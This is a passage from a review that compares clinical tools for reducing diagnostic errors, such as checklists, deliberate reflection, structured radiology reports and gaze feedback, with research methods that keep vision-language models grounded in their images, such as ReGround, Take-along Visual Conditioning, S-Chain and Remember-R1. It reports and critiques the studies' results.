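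Evidence from real patients is sparse. In *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (2019), Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues found 26 studies of audit and communication methods that clinicians had tried in practice, nine of them randomised. One of the 26 compared checklists for particular symptoms with a general checklist in an emergency department. It concluded that the checklists suggested additional diagnoses and prevented errors, but it had a sample of 15 and did not assign the checklists at random.

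### General reminders about bias

General reminders have done worse. AHRQ describes a randomised trial of "SLOW", four prompts that ask doctors whether they are sure and why, what data are missing, whether the opposite might be true, and what the worst case could be. Doctors who used the prompts on written cases were no more accurate than those who did not. In Shimizu's experiment, a general debiasing checklist did not help on easy or difficult cases. AHRQ concludes that checklists with specific medical content look more promising, though it calls the evidence thin.

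A reminder might help someone who has a good alternative in mind but has not taken it seriously. But doctors who have settled on a wrong diagnosis often think they have already considered the alternatives, and asking "what else can it be?" gives them no new reason to doubt their diagnosis.

### Checklists and the second abnormality

A checklist seems likely to reduce satisfaction of search, because a radiologist who has found a nodule would still have to check the ribs, the heart and the diaphragm. The idea gained support from the experiment in which Berbaum and colleagues had observers describe aloud what they were attending to. Adding a nodule to the X-rays did not make these observers worse at detecting other abnormalities, perhaps because describing their search had led them to form informal checklists.

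In *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2006) then tested a formal checklist. Twenty observers read 57 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule again had no effect on their detection of other abnormalities, which was the goal, but they detected those abnormalities much less well than observers who had described their search aloud. The researchers measured detection as the probability that a reader rates a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was 0.68 with the checklist and 0.75 with the spoken descriptions.

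A checklist can remove satisfaction of search without improving detection. Suppose that readers detect a rib fracture 80% of the time when it is the only abnormality and 70% when there is also a nodule. With a checklist, they detect it 68% of the time in both cases. The ten-point difference has disappeared, but they miss more fractures than before.

The observers in 2006 had to turn away from the image to use the checklist, which may have caused some of the damage. Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, avoided this problem by using a spoken checklist with 20 radiologists and 64 X-rays. Adding a nodule still made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities. Berbaum and Krupinski's repeat of the original experiment had already shown that the effect had become one of willingness to report,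 and a checklist that directs radiologists to look at the ribs does not change how much evidence they require before reporting a fracture.

Students may benefit more because they have not yet developed a routine. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, had 40 medical students read 18 chest X-rays and gave half of the students a checklist. It listed seven anatomical areas, with pitfalls and commonly missed diagnoses for each. On the 13 images with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities and the others found 41.9%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the three images with a single abnormality or the two normal ones.

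The benefit may have come with more false findings, which the test could not measure. Students earned points for abnormalities they found on abnormal images, so reporting more things would tend to raise the score. Both groups made ungrounded claims in almost two-thirds of their readings of normal images, but the test included only two such images, too few to show whether the checklist made this better or worse. Kok and colleagues also didn't compare detection of the same abnormality alone and alongside another, so their result shows better detection in images with several abnormalities but doesn't show that the checklist prevents satisfaction of search.

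### Guided reflection step by step

Guided reflection addresses the interpretation of the evidence more than the search for it. Silvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed the best-known version, which they call deliberate reflection. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe the steps:

1. Read the case and give a first diagnosis.
2. Go back to the case and list the findings that support this diagnosis.
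3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings that should be present if it were right but are absent.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and go through steps 2 to 4 for it, then do the same for another.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose a final one.

The case of the 17-year-old with pneumonia on his chest CT shows how this might work. His fever and the shadows in his lungs supported pneumonia, but the damage to his ribs made an ordinary case less likely, and he had not recovered on antibiotics as expected. Someone who wrote all this down would have a strong reason to consider tuberculosis. But the doctor can list the damaged ribs only after noticing them, so the procedure depends on the doctor re-examining the images properly at step 2.

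Absent findings are easy to overlook, so they should have their own step. In Sibbald and Cavalcanti's study, almost no residents made the right diagnosis when absent findings were the only clue.

### Where reflection helped and where it did not

Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, note that guided reflection was the most consistently successful method in their earlier review, across five studies. According to Kuhn and colleagues, it has helped mainly with complex cases and in situations likely to cause bias, such as when a patient superficially resembles a recent one or distracts the doctor with disruptive behaviour.

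In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019) tested the method with 12 pictures of skin conditions, which they showed to 61 final-year students in Brazil without any patient history. The students had 30 seconds to give a first diagnosis. For the next three and a half minutes, one group listed visual features for and against that diagnosis and two alternatives, while the other searched for medical terms in a word puzzle. Both groups then gave a final diagnosis. The reflection group got 49.7% of these right, and the puzzle group got 38.4%.

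The 11-point difference overstates the effect of reflection because the reflection group's first diagnoses were already more accurate, at 46.0% against 40.5%. During the task, its accuracy rose by 3.8 points and the puzzle group's fell by 2.1, so the benefit was closer to 6 points, or less than one extra correct diagnosis for every 12 pictures a student saw. The researchers also assigned whole teaching groups in turn instead of randomising individual students.

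The puzzle kept the control group from thinking about the skin condition, so the experiment compares structured reflection with almost no further thought. This makes it hard to tell whether the structure helped, because students might have improved as much by looking at the picture for another three and a half minutes.

Reflection also helped more on the six pictures that students found easier, where final scores were 76.8% with reflection and 60.1% without. On the six harder pictures, the scores were 22.7% and 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. This pattern fits the view that reflection helps people use knowledge they already have. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that reflection mainly helps on complex cases. However, the researchers divided the pictures by difficulty only after seeing the results, and a picture can be difficult without being complex.

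Lambe and colleagues randomly assigned 186 medical students to give their first impression of four written cases or to reflect on them and find either two or six alternatives to the first diagnosis. Final accuracy was 47% for first impressions, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six, but the differences were not significant. Students who had to find six alternatives found only three on average.

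The reflecting students changed 70 diagnoses, 30 from wrong to right and 40 from right to wrong. That split could be due to chance, but it shows no sign of a benefit. When Monteiro's residents could choose what to reconsider, they changed far more diagnoses from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The residents could have done better because they knew more medicine than the students, or because having to argue in writing for every alternative, as the students did, makes poor alternatives look better than they are.

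Lambe and colleagues found the correct diagnosis somewhere in students' answers in 70% of cases with two alternatives and 72% with six, but students chose it as their final diagnosis far less often. Like the Berlin students, they could think of the right diagnosis but not recognise that it was right. Reflection had made them consider more possibilities but had not helped them choose between them.

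The researchers suggest that students may reason analytically even when asked for a first impression, which would leave little for reflection to add. They also note that their cases, though difficult, did not involve several diseases at once. Both explanations are plausible, but the first would apply to the Brazilian students too.

A tool has limited value if doctors use it only when a researcher hands them a form. Kuhn and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to teach deliberate reflection through experts' worked examples was ineffective. It is evidently harder to get doctors to follow the steps unprompted on later cases than to improve a diagnosis while they are following them.

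### What a structured report requires

Radiologists traditionally dictate or type a report in their own words. A structured report replaces some or all of this with a template. The template in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues, 2025) covers heart size, lung congestion, and three other conditions on each side of the chest. The reader grades each item from absent to severe using a drop-down list.

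A report template can act as a checklist of what to inspect. An item for fluid around the left lung, for example, prompts the radiologist to look there. But a template can also draw the radiologist's eyes away from the image to a menu. *ESR paper on structured reporting in radiology*, a 2023 statement from the European Society of Radiology, treats this as a major obstacle and discusses voice control as one way for radiologists to fill in a template while still looking at the images.

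Templates can also turn an omission into an unsupported claim. In the Khoobi template, every item was set to "none" or "normal" until the person filling it in changed it. Someone writing a free-text report who forgot to check for fluid would probably not mention it, and a doctor reading the report could see the gap. In the template, the same lapse produces a statement that there is no fluid.

### More complete reports

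Structured reports often contain more information. In *Structured reporting of x-rays for atraumatic shoulder pain*, templates made reports more complete and better overall, and the surgeons who received the reports clearly preferred the structured ones.

*The influence of structured reporting on the accuracy of head and neck sonographies* (Weimer, Künzel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. The trial randomly assigned 128 doctors on an ultrasound course to write free-text or structured reports about supplied images. Structured reports scored 72.4% for completeness and 77.3% for accuracy, compared with 20.5% and 12.5% for free-text reports.

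Weimer and colleagues scored accuracy by comparing each report with an expert's model report, item by item, and gave credit for correctly stating that a structure was normal. A free-text report that identified the disease but did not mention the healthy thyroid lost points. The accuracy score therefore does not mean that doctors with templates made six times as many correct diagnoses, and the researchers say that their measure is different from diagnostic accuracy.

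The instructions were also a problem, because participants were supposed to report as unremarkable any structure that the supplied images did not show. Calling an unseen structure normal is an ungrounded claim, but a template makes it easy and the scoring rewarded it.

Within each format, more complete reports were not much more accurate. The correlation between completeness and accuracy was 0.85 across all reports, but only 0.30 among structured reports and 0.02 among free-text reports. The high overall correlation mostly reflects the gap between the two formats.

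*Structured Reporting in Neuroradiology*, a pilot study of brain tumours, shows that an item on a template does not guarantee that the reader sees the abnormality. The structured reports included many details that the free-text reports left out. But the expert who filled them in missed a tumour on a nerve, a bulge in an artery and a small stroke, although the template had items for tumours, blood vessels and the scan signal that reveals strokes. The free-text reports also described the main tumour's texture more clearly, such as which areas were solid and which had died, so anyone who later relied on the structured report would miss that detail.

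### Accuracy and eye movements with templates

Johnson, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation*, tested whether a template makes radiologists' reports more accurate. Thirty-four residents dictated reports on the same 25 brain MRI scans of patients with suspected stroke. Four months later they reported on the scans again, 18 using structured reporting software and 16 dictating as before.

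| Score out of 100 | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, software in second round | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Accuracy, dictation both times | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Completeness, software in second round | 68.7 | 54.3 |
| Completeness, dictation both times | 67.8 | 71.7 |

Residents using the structured reporting software chose standard words and phrases from a pull-down menu, according to Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *Structured Reporting Software Creates Less Complete and Accurate Radiology Reports* (2009). The software then turned their choices into complete sentences, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology residents score lower using structured reports*. It lowered accuracy by 3.8 points and completeness by 18.3, compared with the change in the dictation group. The residents' most common complaints were that the software restricted what they could report and took too long.

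Johnson graded all 1,700 reports herself, and the standard sentences probably revealed which ones came from the software. The result may also reflect an awkward program more than templates in general. Still, it shows that a template can make reports less complete, even though templates are supposed to improve completeness.

Khoobi and colleagues tracked the eyes of eight readers (six residents and two medical students) as they reported on 35 chest X-rays, first in free text and then with a template. They measured accuracy as agreement with the majority view of six experts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy barely differed, at 0.58 with free text and 0.60 with the template, but the average time per X-ray fell from 88 to 37 seconds.

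The readers looked at the report for 11.4 seconds per X-ray with free text and 4.8 seconds with the template. They looked at the image for 18.2 seconds with free text and 11.3 seconds with the template, although this fall was not statistically significant. The image's share of this viewing time therefore rose from 61% to 70%, even though they did not look at it for longer. With the template, readers concentrated on the regions it covered and looked less at the tops of the lungs and at structures outside the heart and lungs.

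The test could not show whether that narrower search did harm, because the accuracy score covered only items in the template, which had none for broken ribs or pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). All the readers used free text first and the template in a later session, with the same X-rays, so some of the increase in speed may have come from practice. To limit this, the researchers left at least two weeks between sessions and gave no feedback.

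The two experiments may disagree because their participants wrote reports differently. Khoobi's readers typed their free-text reports, so they had to look away from the X-ray, and they did this less with the template. Johnson's residents dictated, so they could look at the scan while speaking, but the software gave them a menu to look at instead. Khoobi and colleagues suggest the same explanation for a small study by Harris and colleagues, in which a template slowed the reading of brain scans and drew attention from the image to the report.

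In a third session, Khoobi's readers got a template that an AI model had already filled in. Agreement with the experts rose to 0.71 and time fell to 25 seconds. Since the readers spent less time looking at the X-ray, they presumably improved because the suggestions were good. The model alone scored 0.81, so readers would have done better on average by accepting all its suggestions, but that would not hold for a less accurate model.

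### Access, specific items and time

Extra time alone does not seem to be enough. The Berlin students spent the longest on cases where their list lacked the answer, but gained nothing. Khoobi's readers had no measured loss of accuracy when they took less than half the time, though much of the time saved was typing time.

Across the two experiments by Sibbald and colleagues, clinicians improved when they had both the evidence and specific items to look for. A checklist did not help without the simulator, and clinicians told only to check an ECG that was still on the screen corrected almost no errors. Monteiro's experiment fits this pattern, since residents who could reread the full case but had no checklist were no more accurate than those who could not reread it.

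But specific items can work in different ways. "Rhythm" prompts a doctor to look at the recording again, whereas "pneumonia" on a list of diagnoses gives the doctor a possible answer. The Berlin students had access to the same tests in every condition, and their large gain came from having the answer on the list, which improved their knowledge or recall rather than their contact with the evidence.

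A better experiment would randomly assign doctors to receive a checklist or a plain instruction, with or without the evidence in front of them, and give all four groups the same amount of time. If the benefit comes from re-examining the evidence, both groups with access to it should improve. If the checklist mainly helps by prompting memory, it should help even without access. If doctors need to be told where to look and also be able to look there, only the group with both the checklist and the evidence should improve. The experiment should also count false findings, because a checklist that makes doctors report more of everything could seem successful if only real abnormalities were counted.

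## Tests of methods that return a model to its evidence

Checklists helped clinicians most when they named something specific to look for and the patient or recording was still available. Researchers have tested similar ideas in vision-language models. Some methods show the model its image again or help it read the image better at the start. Others require it to cite part of the image at each step, or train it to keep using the image as it writes.

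### When a model writes that it will check the image

Reasoning models often write phrases such as "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models then look at the image again. They made 800 pairs of similar images for which the same question had different answers. After a model had reasoned about one image, they added a sentence about checking the image to the end of its reasoning trace, swapped in the other image and let the model continue.

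The largest model tested, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B, answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when it saw only the second image, but only 34.1% after a swap. The version without long reasoning fell less, from 81.1% to 61.3%. When the user asked the thinking version in a new message to check the image, its accuracy rose to 85.4%, although the misleading trace was still in its input.

Nobody swaps images in normal use, so these figures give little indication of how often models go wrong, but they do show that a model can write about checking an image without using it much. The added sentence did not cause this problem, because two thinking models wrote similar phrases unprompted in 93% and 97% of their traces, and swapping the image at those points did about as much harm.

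Lack of attention to the image explains part of the failure. When Shi and colleagues doubled the attention weights on the image tokens, the accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. The model scored 76.0% without a swap, so the extra attention recovered less than half of the loss.

### Showing the image again

Peng, Lv and Hu (2026), in *ReGround*, trained models to ask for a second look and had a program provide it. The method has four steps:

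1. The model reasons about the image and reaches a first answer.
2. If it decides to recheck, it writes a short cue about what to look at. In one geometry problem, the cue was to check whether two lines were parallel.
3. The program supplies the same image again, after the cue.
4. The model reasons again and gives a final answer.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 68,477 worked examples, about half of them without a recheck. A larger model from the same family wrote the cues, under instructions to name what needed checking but not the correct answer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning. A correct answer earned 1.0 after a recheck and 0.6 without one, while a wrong answer earned 0.4 after a recheck and −0.1 without one. The 0.4 was meant to keep the model rechecking early in training, but it also rewards rechecks that don't help.

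Peng and colleagues trained another version of the model to reconsider its answer from the text alone, to find out what the second copy of the image contributed. They also replaced the model's own cues with others. The table shows the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points. MathVision contains competition mathematics problems with pictures.

| Method | MathVista | MathVision | HallusionBench |
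|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same examples as single traces, no recheck | +0.6 | +0.4 | +1.4 |
| Recheck from text only | +0.9 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Recheck with the image | +2.4 | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Text only, with reinforcement learning | +1.7 | +1.2 | +3.6 |
| Image, with reinforcement learning | +3.8 | +2.8 | +6.8 |
| Image, with a generic cue | −0.8 | +0.2 | −2.1 |
| Image, with cues from the larger model | +4.2 | +3.5 | +8.6 |

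Rechecking with the image gained more than twice as much as rechecking from text. The three benchmarks have 2,255 questions in total, so a difference of a point or two on one of them could be due to chance. But rechecking with the image gave the larger gain on all three, both before and after reinforcement learning.

The generic cue was "Please look at the image again carefully." In one example, the model had correctly counted nine objects that met certain conditions. After the generic cue, it recounted, mistook a cyan cylinder for a yellow one, and changed its answer to eight. With a targeted cue to check the material of a blue sphere and look for yellow objects, it kept the right answer.

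### When a second look does harm

Rechecking can spoil correct answers as well as fix wrong ones. Peng and colleagues trained versions of the model with different rewards, which made them recheck more or less often. On MathVista, the results included:

| Questions rechecked | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 1.6% | 0.5% | 69.3% |
| 44.8% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 72.0% |
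| 63.5% | 5.0% | 4.2% | 69.0% |
| 74.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 67.7% |

The percentages of corrected and spoiled answers are shares of all questions. When the recheck rate rose above about 45%, the model spoiled far more right answers without correcting more mistakes. At the highest rate, it did worse than the original model, which scored 68.2%. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) likewise notes that self-correction is often unstable without reliable outside feedback.

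The model learned to recheck less often partly from training examples that contained no recheck. When the researchers left these out of the first stage of training, the recheck rate on one benchmark rose from about 32% to 85%, and accuracy on HallusionBench fell by 2.5 points. Leaving out examples in which the first answer was right but poorly supported by the image lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. A larger model had picked out those examples, and nobody has measured how well its judgements agree with people's.

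### How this compares with re-examining a patient

In the closest clinical experiment, residents used a checklist with or without access to the simulated patient, and only those with access improved. The generic cue also resembles the plain instruction to check an ECG, which corrected very few errors. Both people and models did best when they had access to the evidence and something specific to look for.

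The comparison fails in one important respect, because a resident who listens to the heart again can hear a sound he or she missed before, while ReGround supplies the same image tokens and so gives the model no new evidence. On three benchmarks where the important details were small or spread across the image, the method came within 0.3 points of the best rival but did not beat it. One of the rivals, Thyme, can crop and enlarge parts of the picture.

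The second look raised average accuracy across MathVista, MathVision and HallusionBench from 61.2% to 66.1%, and time per question from 0.79 to 1.39 seconds. A recheck adds about as many tokens as the image contains, so rechecking a CT scan of many slices would take more computation.

### Returning the image at a fixed point

Sun and colleagues had found that QVQ-72B hardly needed its image in the second half of a trace. In their method, Take-along Visual Conditioning, a program automatically interrupts the trace halfway through, inserts a sentence such as "Let me see the image again", and adds a compressed copy of the image after the text written so far. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on traces with the same kind of interruption.

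Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems rose from 33.9% to 43.2%. Ordinary training on the same collection of traces, without returning the image, raised it to 38.3%. Returning the image therefore accounts for about 5 of the 9 points. Returning it only during training gave 41.4%, and returning it only during testing gave 41.0%.

The inserted sentence is as vague as the generic cue that did harm in the other experiment. The results may differ because Sun's model was trained with such sentences, whereas ReGround's examples taught the model to follow specific cues. A generic reminder may therefore help a model that has learned how to respond to it.

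The compressed copy kept only one token for every block of 16, yet accuracy was the same as with the full copy. A geometry diagram probably stays readable after compression because its lines and labels are large, but a nodule of a few millimetres might be lost. The result therefore does not justify compressing medical images.

Models can also learn to recover from their own mistakes. In *Visually Grounded Self-Reflection for Vision-Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Tang, Yin and Durrett (2026) randomly masked the opening parts of traces during training so that the model would learn to correct early mistakes rather than make them. This improved accuracy on charts, tables and navigation tasks that differed from the training examples. However, *Reflect to Inform* (2026) found that a model that reproduces a template for reflection does not necessarily use the image.

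### Helping the model with its first look

A second look helps little if the model misreads the image the same way again. Wu and colleagues gave their models coordinates and expert descriptions to improve the first reading. They took the questions from SLAKE, the only one of their five medical benchmarks with the relevant regions marked. The table shows accuracy for three of the models.

| Model | Reasoning, no help | Reasoning, description | Reasoning, both | Direct answer, both |
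|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.2% | 81.2% | 84.5% | 84.4% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 75.8% | 78.5% | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 63.2% | 71.8% | 77.9% | 88.5% |

With both kinds of help, Qwen3-VL's accuracy with reasoning rose by more than 18 points and was no longer lower than its accuracy with direct answers. Accuracy with direct answers also rose by 12 points, which means much of the gain did not come from reasoning.

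The models seem to have lacked different information. The description alone added 15 points for Qwen3-VL but less than 3 for Lingshu, which gained 7 from the coordinates alone. A medical model may describe a lesion well enough once it is given the location, while a general model may also need a description of what is there. This is only a plausible reading, because few models were tested.

These gains are larger than those from showing the image again, but they come from information the model did not have. Whoever marks the correct region has already found the abnormality. Wu and colleagues therefore describe the expert text as a kind of oracle, meant to test their explanation of the errors. The experiment shows what models could do if their first reading of the image were better, but it does not provide a way to improve that reading.

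Since wrong help did harm, its value depends on how often it is right. Suppose that Qwen3-VL scores 84.5% with correct help and 40% with wrong help, where the second figure is invented. If a share c of the help is correct, its accuracy is

0.845c + 0.40(1 − c)

This exceeds the model's unaided accuracy with reasoning (66.2%) only when c is above about 0.59, and its unaided accuracy with direct answers (71.9%) only when c is above about 0.72. With a system that finds the right region in two cases out of three, the model would therefore be less accurate than if it gave a one-word answer without help.

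Wu and colleagues suggest taking the help from documents that hospitals already have, such as radiologists' notes and referral letters. This would take little extra work, but a model that relies on an earlier report would repeat its errors. The same mistake was made with the recurrent breast cancer that earlier reports had called a scar.

Radiologists got similar help from a computer that circled parts of a chest X-ray, and medical students got it from a list of possible diagnoses. Unlike the marks on SLAKE, the circles based on the radiologist's own gaze did not require anyone to know where the tumour was. The list of diagnoses is more like the expert description, since it helped only when it contained the answer.

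### Medical traces that cite a region

Some researchers require a model to identify the part of the image behind each statement. Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *S-Chain*, made a set of about 12,000 brain MRI images for this purpose. Three doctors worked independently and then agreed on a structured trace for each image. The work took about 2,100 hours. Each trace has four stages:

1. Boxes mark the relevant regions.
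2. A short text describes any abnormality, such as shrinkage of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory.
3. The abnormality receives a grade on a standard clinical scale.
4. The trace ends with a diagnosis of no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia.

Models trained to write such traces diagnosed more images correctly than models trained to give only the diagnosis. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 60.4% for ExGra-Med, a medical model, and from 45.9% to 59.4% for MedGemma. Two general models gained 3 to 5 percentage points. Traces written by GPT-4.1 often had missing or misplaced boxes, and they helped less than the doctors' traces.

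The 1,542 test images came from only nine patients. Images of the same brain are alike, so a model that misjudges one patient may get more than a hundred images wrong. The gains are therefore much less certain than they would be if each image came from a different patient.

### Whether the model used the region it cited

A box in a trace does not prove that the model based its description on what was inside the box. Le-Duc and colleagues tested this by replacing parts of ExGra-Med's trace with the doctors' versions and letting the model complete the rest. Correct boxes alone raised diagnostic accuracy by only about 2 points, to 62%, while correct boxes and descriptions together raised it to 99%.

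The model's own boxes matched the doctors' boxes poorly, so their quality does not explain the small effect of the boxes. The average overlap was 25%, calculated as the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size get that score when 40% of each lies inside the other. The model apparently made little use of the coordinates, whether they were its own or the doctors'.

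The model used the regions better when the researchers drew the correct boxes on the image itself, reaching 73% accuracy. They also changed the training to make the model's internal representation of its description more similar to that of the marked region than to that of the rest of the image. With this change, accuracy without any help rose from 60.4% to 62.5%.

The 99% shows that the diagnosis depended on the description, but not that a grounded description solves the problem of diagnosis, because the doctors' text often nearly gives the answer. For example, one description begins by reporting no atrophy, which points strongly to a healthy brain. Reaching that finding from the image is the difficult part.

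Structured reports have a similar weakness, because a radiologist can leave an item at "normal" without looking, just as a model can write coordinates without using them. But a report template guides a trained reader through one case, while S-Chain trains the model on thousands of worked examples. This training is closer to medical education, where worked examples have had less success in teaching doctors to reflect on their diagnoses.

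### Learning from where people look

The boxes that doctors draw show where the evidence is but not how a person finds it. Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, recorded people's eye movements in 7,109 trials of reading charts, counting objects or searching crowded pictures. A large model then used the image, the question and the list of fixations to write a trace in which every step included a point on the image. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate these traces, then used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers.

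They compared several ways of using the eye movements. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| How the training traces used gaze | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A step for every fixation | 55.9% | 65.3% |
| Steps only at selected fixations | 62.8% | 67.3% |
| Fixations as suggestions, other points allowed | 65.3% | 68.8% |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 68.8% |

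Copying every fixation clearly hurt the model's performance. The model often went back over the same places, confused itself and got stuck in loops. The problem seems to have been the requirement to comment on each fixation, because accuracy after imitation was just as low (55.8%) when the researchers shuffled the fixations between images. People often look back at something because they have forgotten it, and a model with the image still in its input has less need to look back.

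Using fixations as suggestions left final accuracy the same as without gaze, but the traces were better grounded. The share of claims that were supported by the image and had a correctly placed point was 4.4 percentage points higher. An AI model made these judgements, and two people who checked a sample of 100 agreed with it 87–90% of the time.

The two models also used their words differently. The model trained without gaze reached an answer quickly and then did more to verify it, while the gaze-trained model explored more of the image before answering. Both were equally accurate, so the extra verification had no visible advantage over exploring the image first.

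The points in these traces are still only what the model wrote. Sarch and colleagues checked whether the claim and the location matched the image, but a model can pass that check by adding a suitable point to a claim it made for another reason. Covering the cited region and asking again would be a stronger test, because a claim that depends on the region should change.

In radiology, the closest use of gaze is again the computer that circled the places where radiologists had looked for more than a second, which gave them feedback on their own search of that image. The model instead learns from other people's searches of other images, so it has to acquire a general habit.

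### Rewards for staying with the image

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct answer however the model reached it. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, added three rewards for the trace itself:

- The vocabulary reward is higher when the trace mentions more of the things visible in the image, especially late in the trace.
- The memory reward is higher when attention to the image does not fall between the beginning and the end.
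- The region reward is higher when more of the attention to the image goes to the parts that matter for the question.

The memory reward is

r = 1 + (average image attention at the end − average image attention at the start)

A model that gives 30% of its attention to the image at the start and 10% at the end gets a reward of 0.80. If the share falls only to 25%, the reward is 0.95. A model that gives the image 5% throughout gets 1.00. The formula rewards keeping attention steady, however low it is, so on its own it could favour a model that never gave the image much attention. The reward for correct answers presumably counteracts this.

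The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-3B did with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, and with all the rewards.

| Benchmark | Original | Answer reward only | All rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 51.9% | 60.2% | 65.5% |
| MathVision | 20.9% | 21.1% | 24.7% |
| LogicVista | 40.5% | 40.8% | 43.0% |
| MMVet | 53.0% | 60.0% | 63.4% |
| MMMB | 80.6% | 80.7% | 81.0% |
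| MMStar | 54.7% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| RealWorldQA | 65.2% | 64.8% | 65.9% |

The average gain was 5.2 points. The answer reward alone gave 2.4, so the rewards for using the image added about 2.8. They added least on MMMB, a general test, and RealWorldQA, which tests recognition of fine detail in real scenes. This is disappointing for anyone hoping to use the method on X-rays.

Once trained, the model answers questions in the usual way, so the method adds no computation at that stage. Preparing the training data does take extra work. Another model produced keywords and marked regions for 38,657 training examples, and people then checked and corrected its output.

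Attention to the image still declined as the trained model wrote, though more slowly than before. It is unclear how much this decline matters, since information from the image can also reach the answer through words in the trace. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attention does not fully describe what a model is doing. In one example, the original model counted a blue sphere that was not in the image, while the trained model answered correctly. But the benchmarks score answers, so the averages do not show how often the trained model's traces contain claims the image does not support.

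No clinical tool does quite the same thing. The closest is voice control for report templates, but that removes a distraction instead of teaching a new habit.

### Limiting the length of the trace

If length itself lowered accuracy, shortening the trace would be the simplest remedy. In the image-swap experiment, accuracy fell steadily as Shi and colleagues kept more of the earlier trace. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 88.8% with none of it and 34.1% with all of it. But the trace described the wrong image, so a longer portion also contained more false statements and was more likely to include the wrong conclusion. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of these errors.

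Sun and colleagues favored short traces in their training data. When the model that supplied the traces got a question wrong, they had it try eight more times and kept the shortest trace with the right answer. They also removed some of the repeated reflection. They did not test these choices separately, so how much the choices contributed to the results is unknown.

A strict limit on length could also remove useful work. ReGround's model was more accurate than the original and wrote more, averaging 476 tokens per question compared with 269. The extra tokens included the cue and a new reading of the image, so a cap at the original length would often have cut off the recheck.

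Time limits for radiologists are a poor guide to the effects of shortening a model's trace. Radiologists who read CT scans at double speed missed more findings, probably in part because they had less time to look. A model with a shorter trace still has all its image tokens but has less time to work things out, which matters more for solving a geometry problem than for naming an object.

### Clinical and model remedies compared

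The table below pairs each kind of remedy with its nearest clinical counterpart. The effect sizes cannot be ranked against each other because the studies used different questions, starting levels and measures, and some gave the reader or model information that others withheld. Even the same model can score differently on the same benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter model with Take-along Visual Conditioning scored 68.1% on MathVista in the test by Sun and colleagues but 62.1% in the comparison by Chen and colleagues, a difference of 6 points, which is larger than many of the gains in the table.

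| Clinical tool | Model method | Shared ingredient | Size of effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist with the patient available | ReGround | A specific prompt and access to the evidence | Clinicians: net gain of about 9 points with access, none without. Model: 1.7 to 5.0 points with the image, 0.6 to 2.1 without, before reinforcement learning | The model sees the same tokens again and may abandon a right answer |
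| A second look at the evidence | Take-along Visual Conditioning | A return to the evidence partway through | Clinicians: no gain in accuracy from rereading a case without a checklist. Model: about 5 points beyond ordinary training | The timing is fixed, and compression may remove small details |
| Circled areas and lists of diagnoses | Marked regions and expert descriptions | Help with where to look or what to consider | Clinicians: 21% better performance with circles, 26 points more correct diagnoses when the list contained the answer. Qwen3-VL: 18 points with reasoning | Somebody must supply the help, and wrong help does harm |
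| Structured report | S-Chain | A required entry for each stage | Clinicians: accuracy 3.8 points lower in one trial, almost unchanged in another. Models: 3 to 14 points | The reader or model can fill in an entry without using the evidence |
| Circles based on the reader's gaze | Gaze-trained reasoning | A record of where people looked | Clinicians: 20% more true reports and 27% fewer false ones. Model: no gain in final accuracy over training without gaze, 4.4 points more well-supported claims | Looking at a place does not ensure a correct reading of it |
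| Voice control for report templates | Remember-R1 | Continued attention to the image during reporting | Clinicians: no measured effect on accuracy. Model: 2.8 points beyond an answer reward alone | Attention is an indirect measure of whether the model uses the image |
| Time limit | Shorter traces | Less deliberation | Clinicians: major misses rose from 10% to 27% at double speed. Models: the best length depends on the task | A limit can remove useful checking along with repetition |
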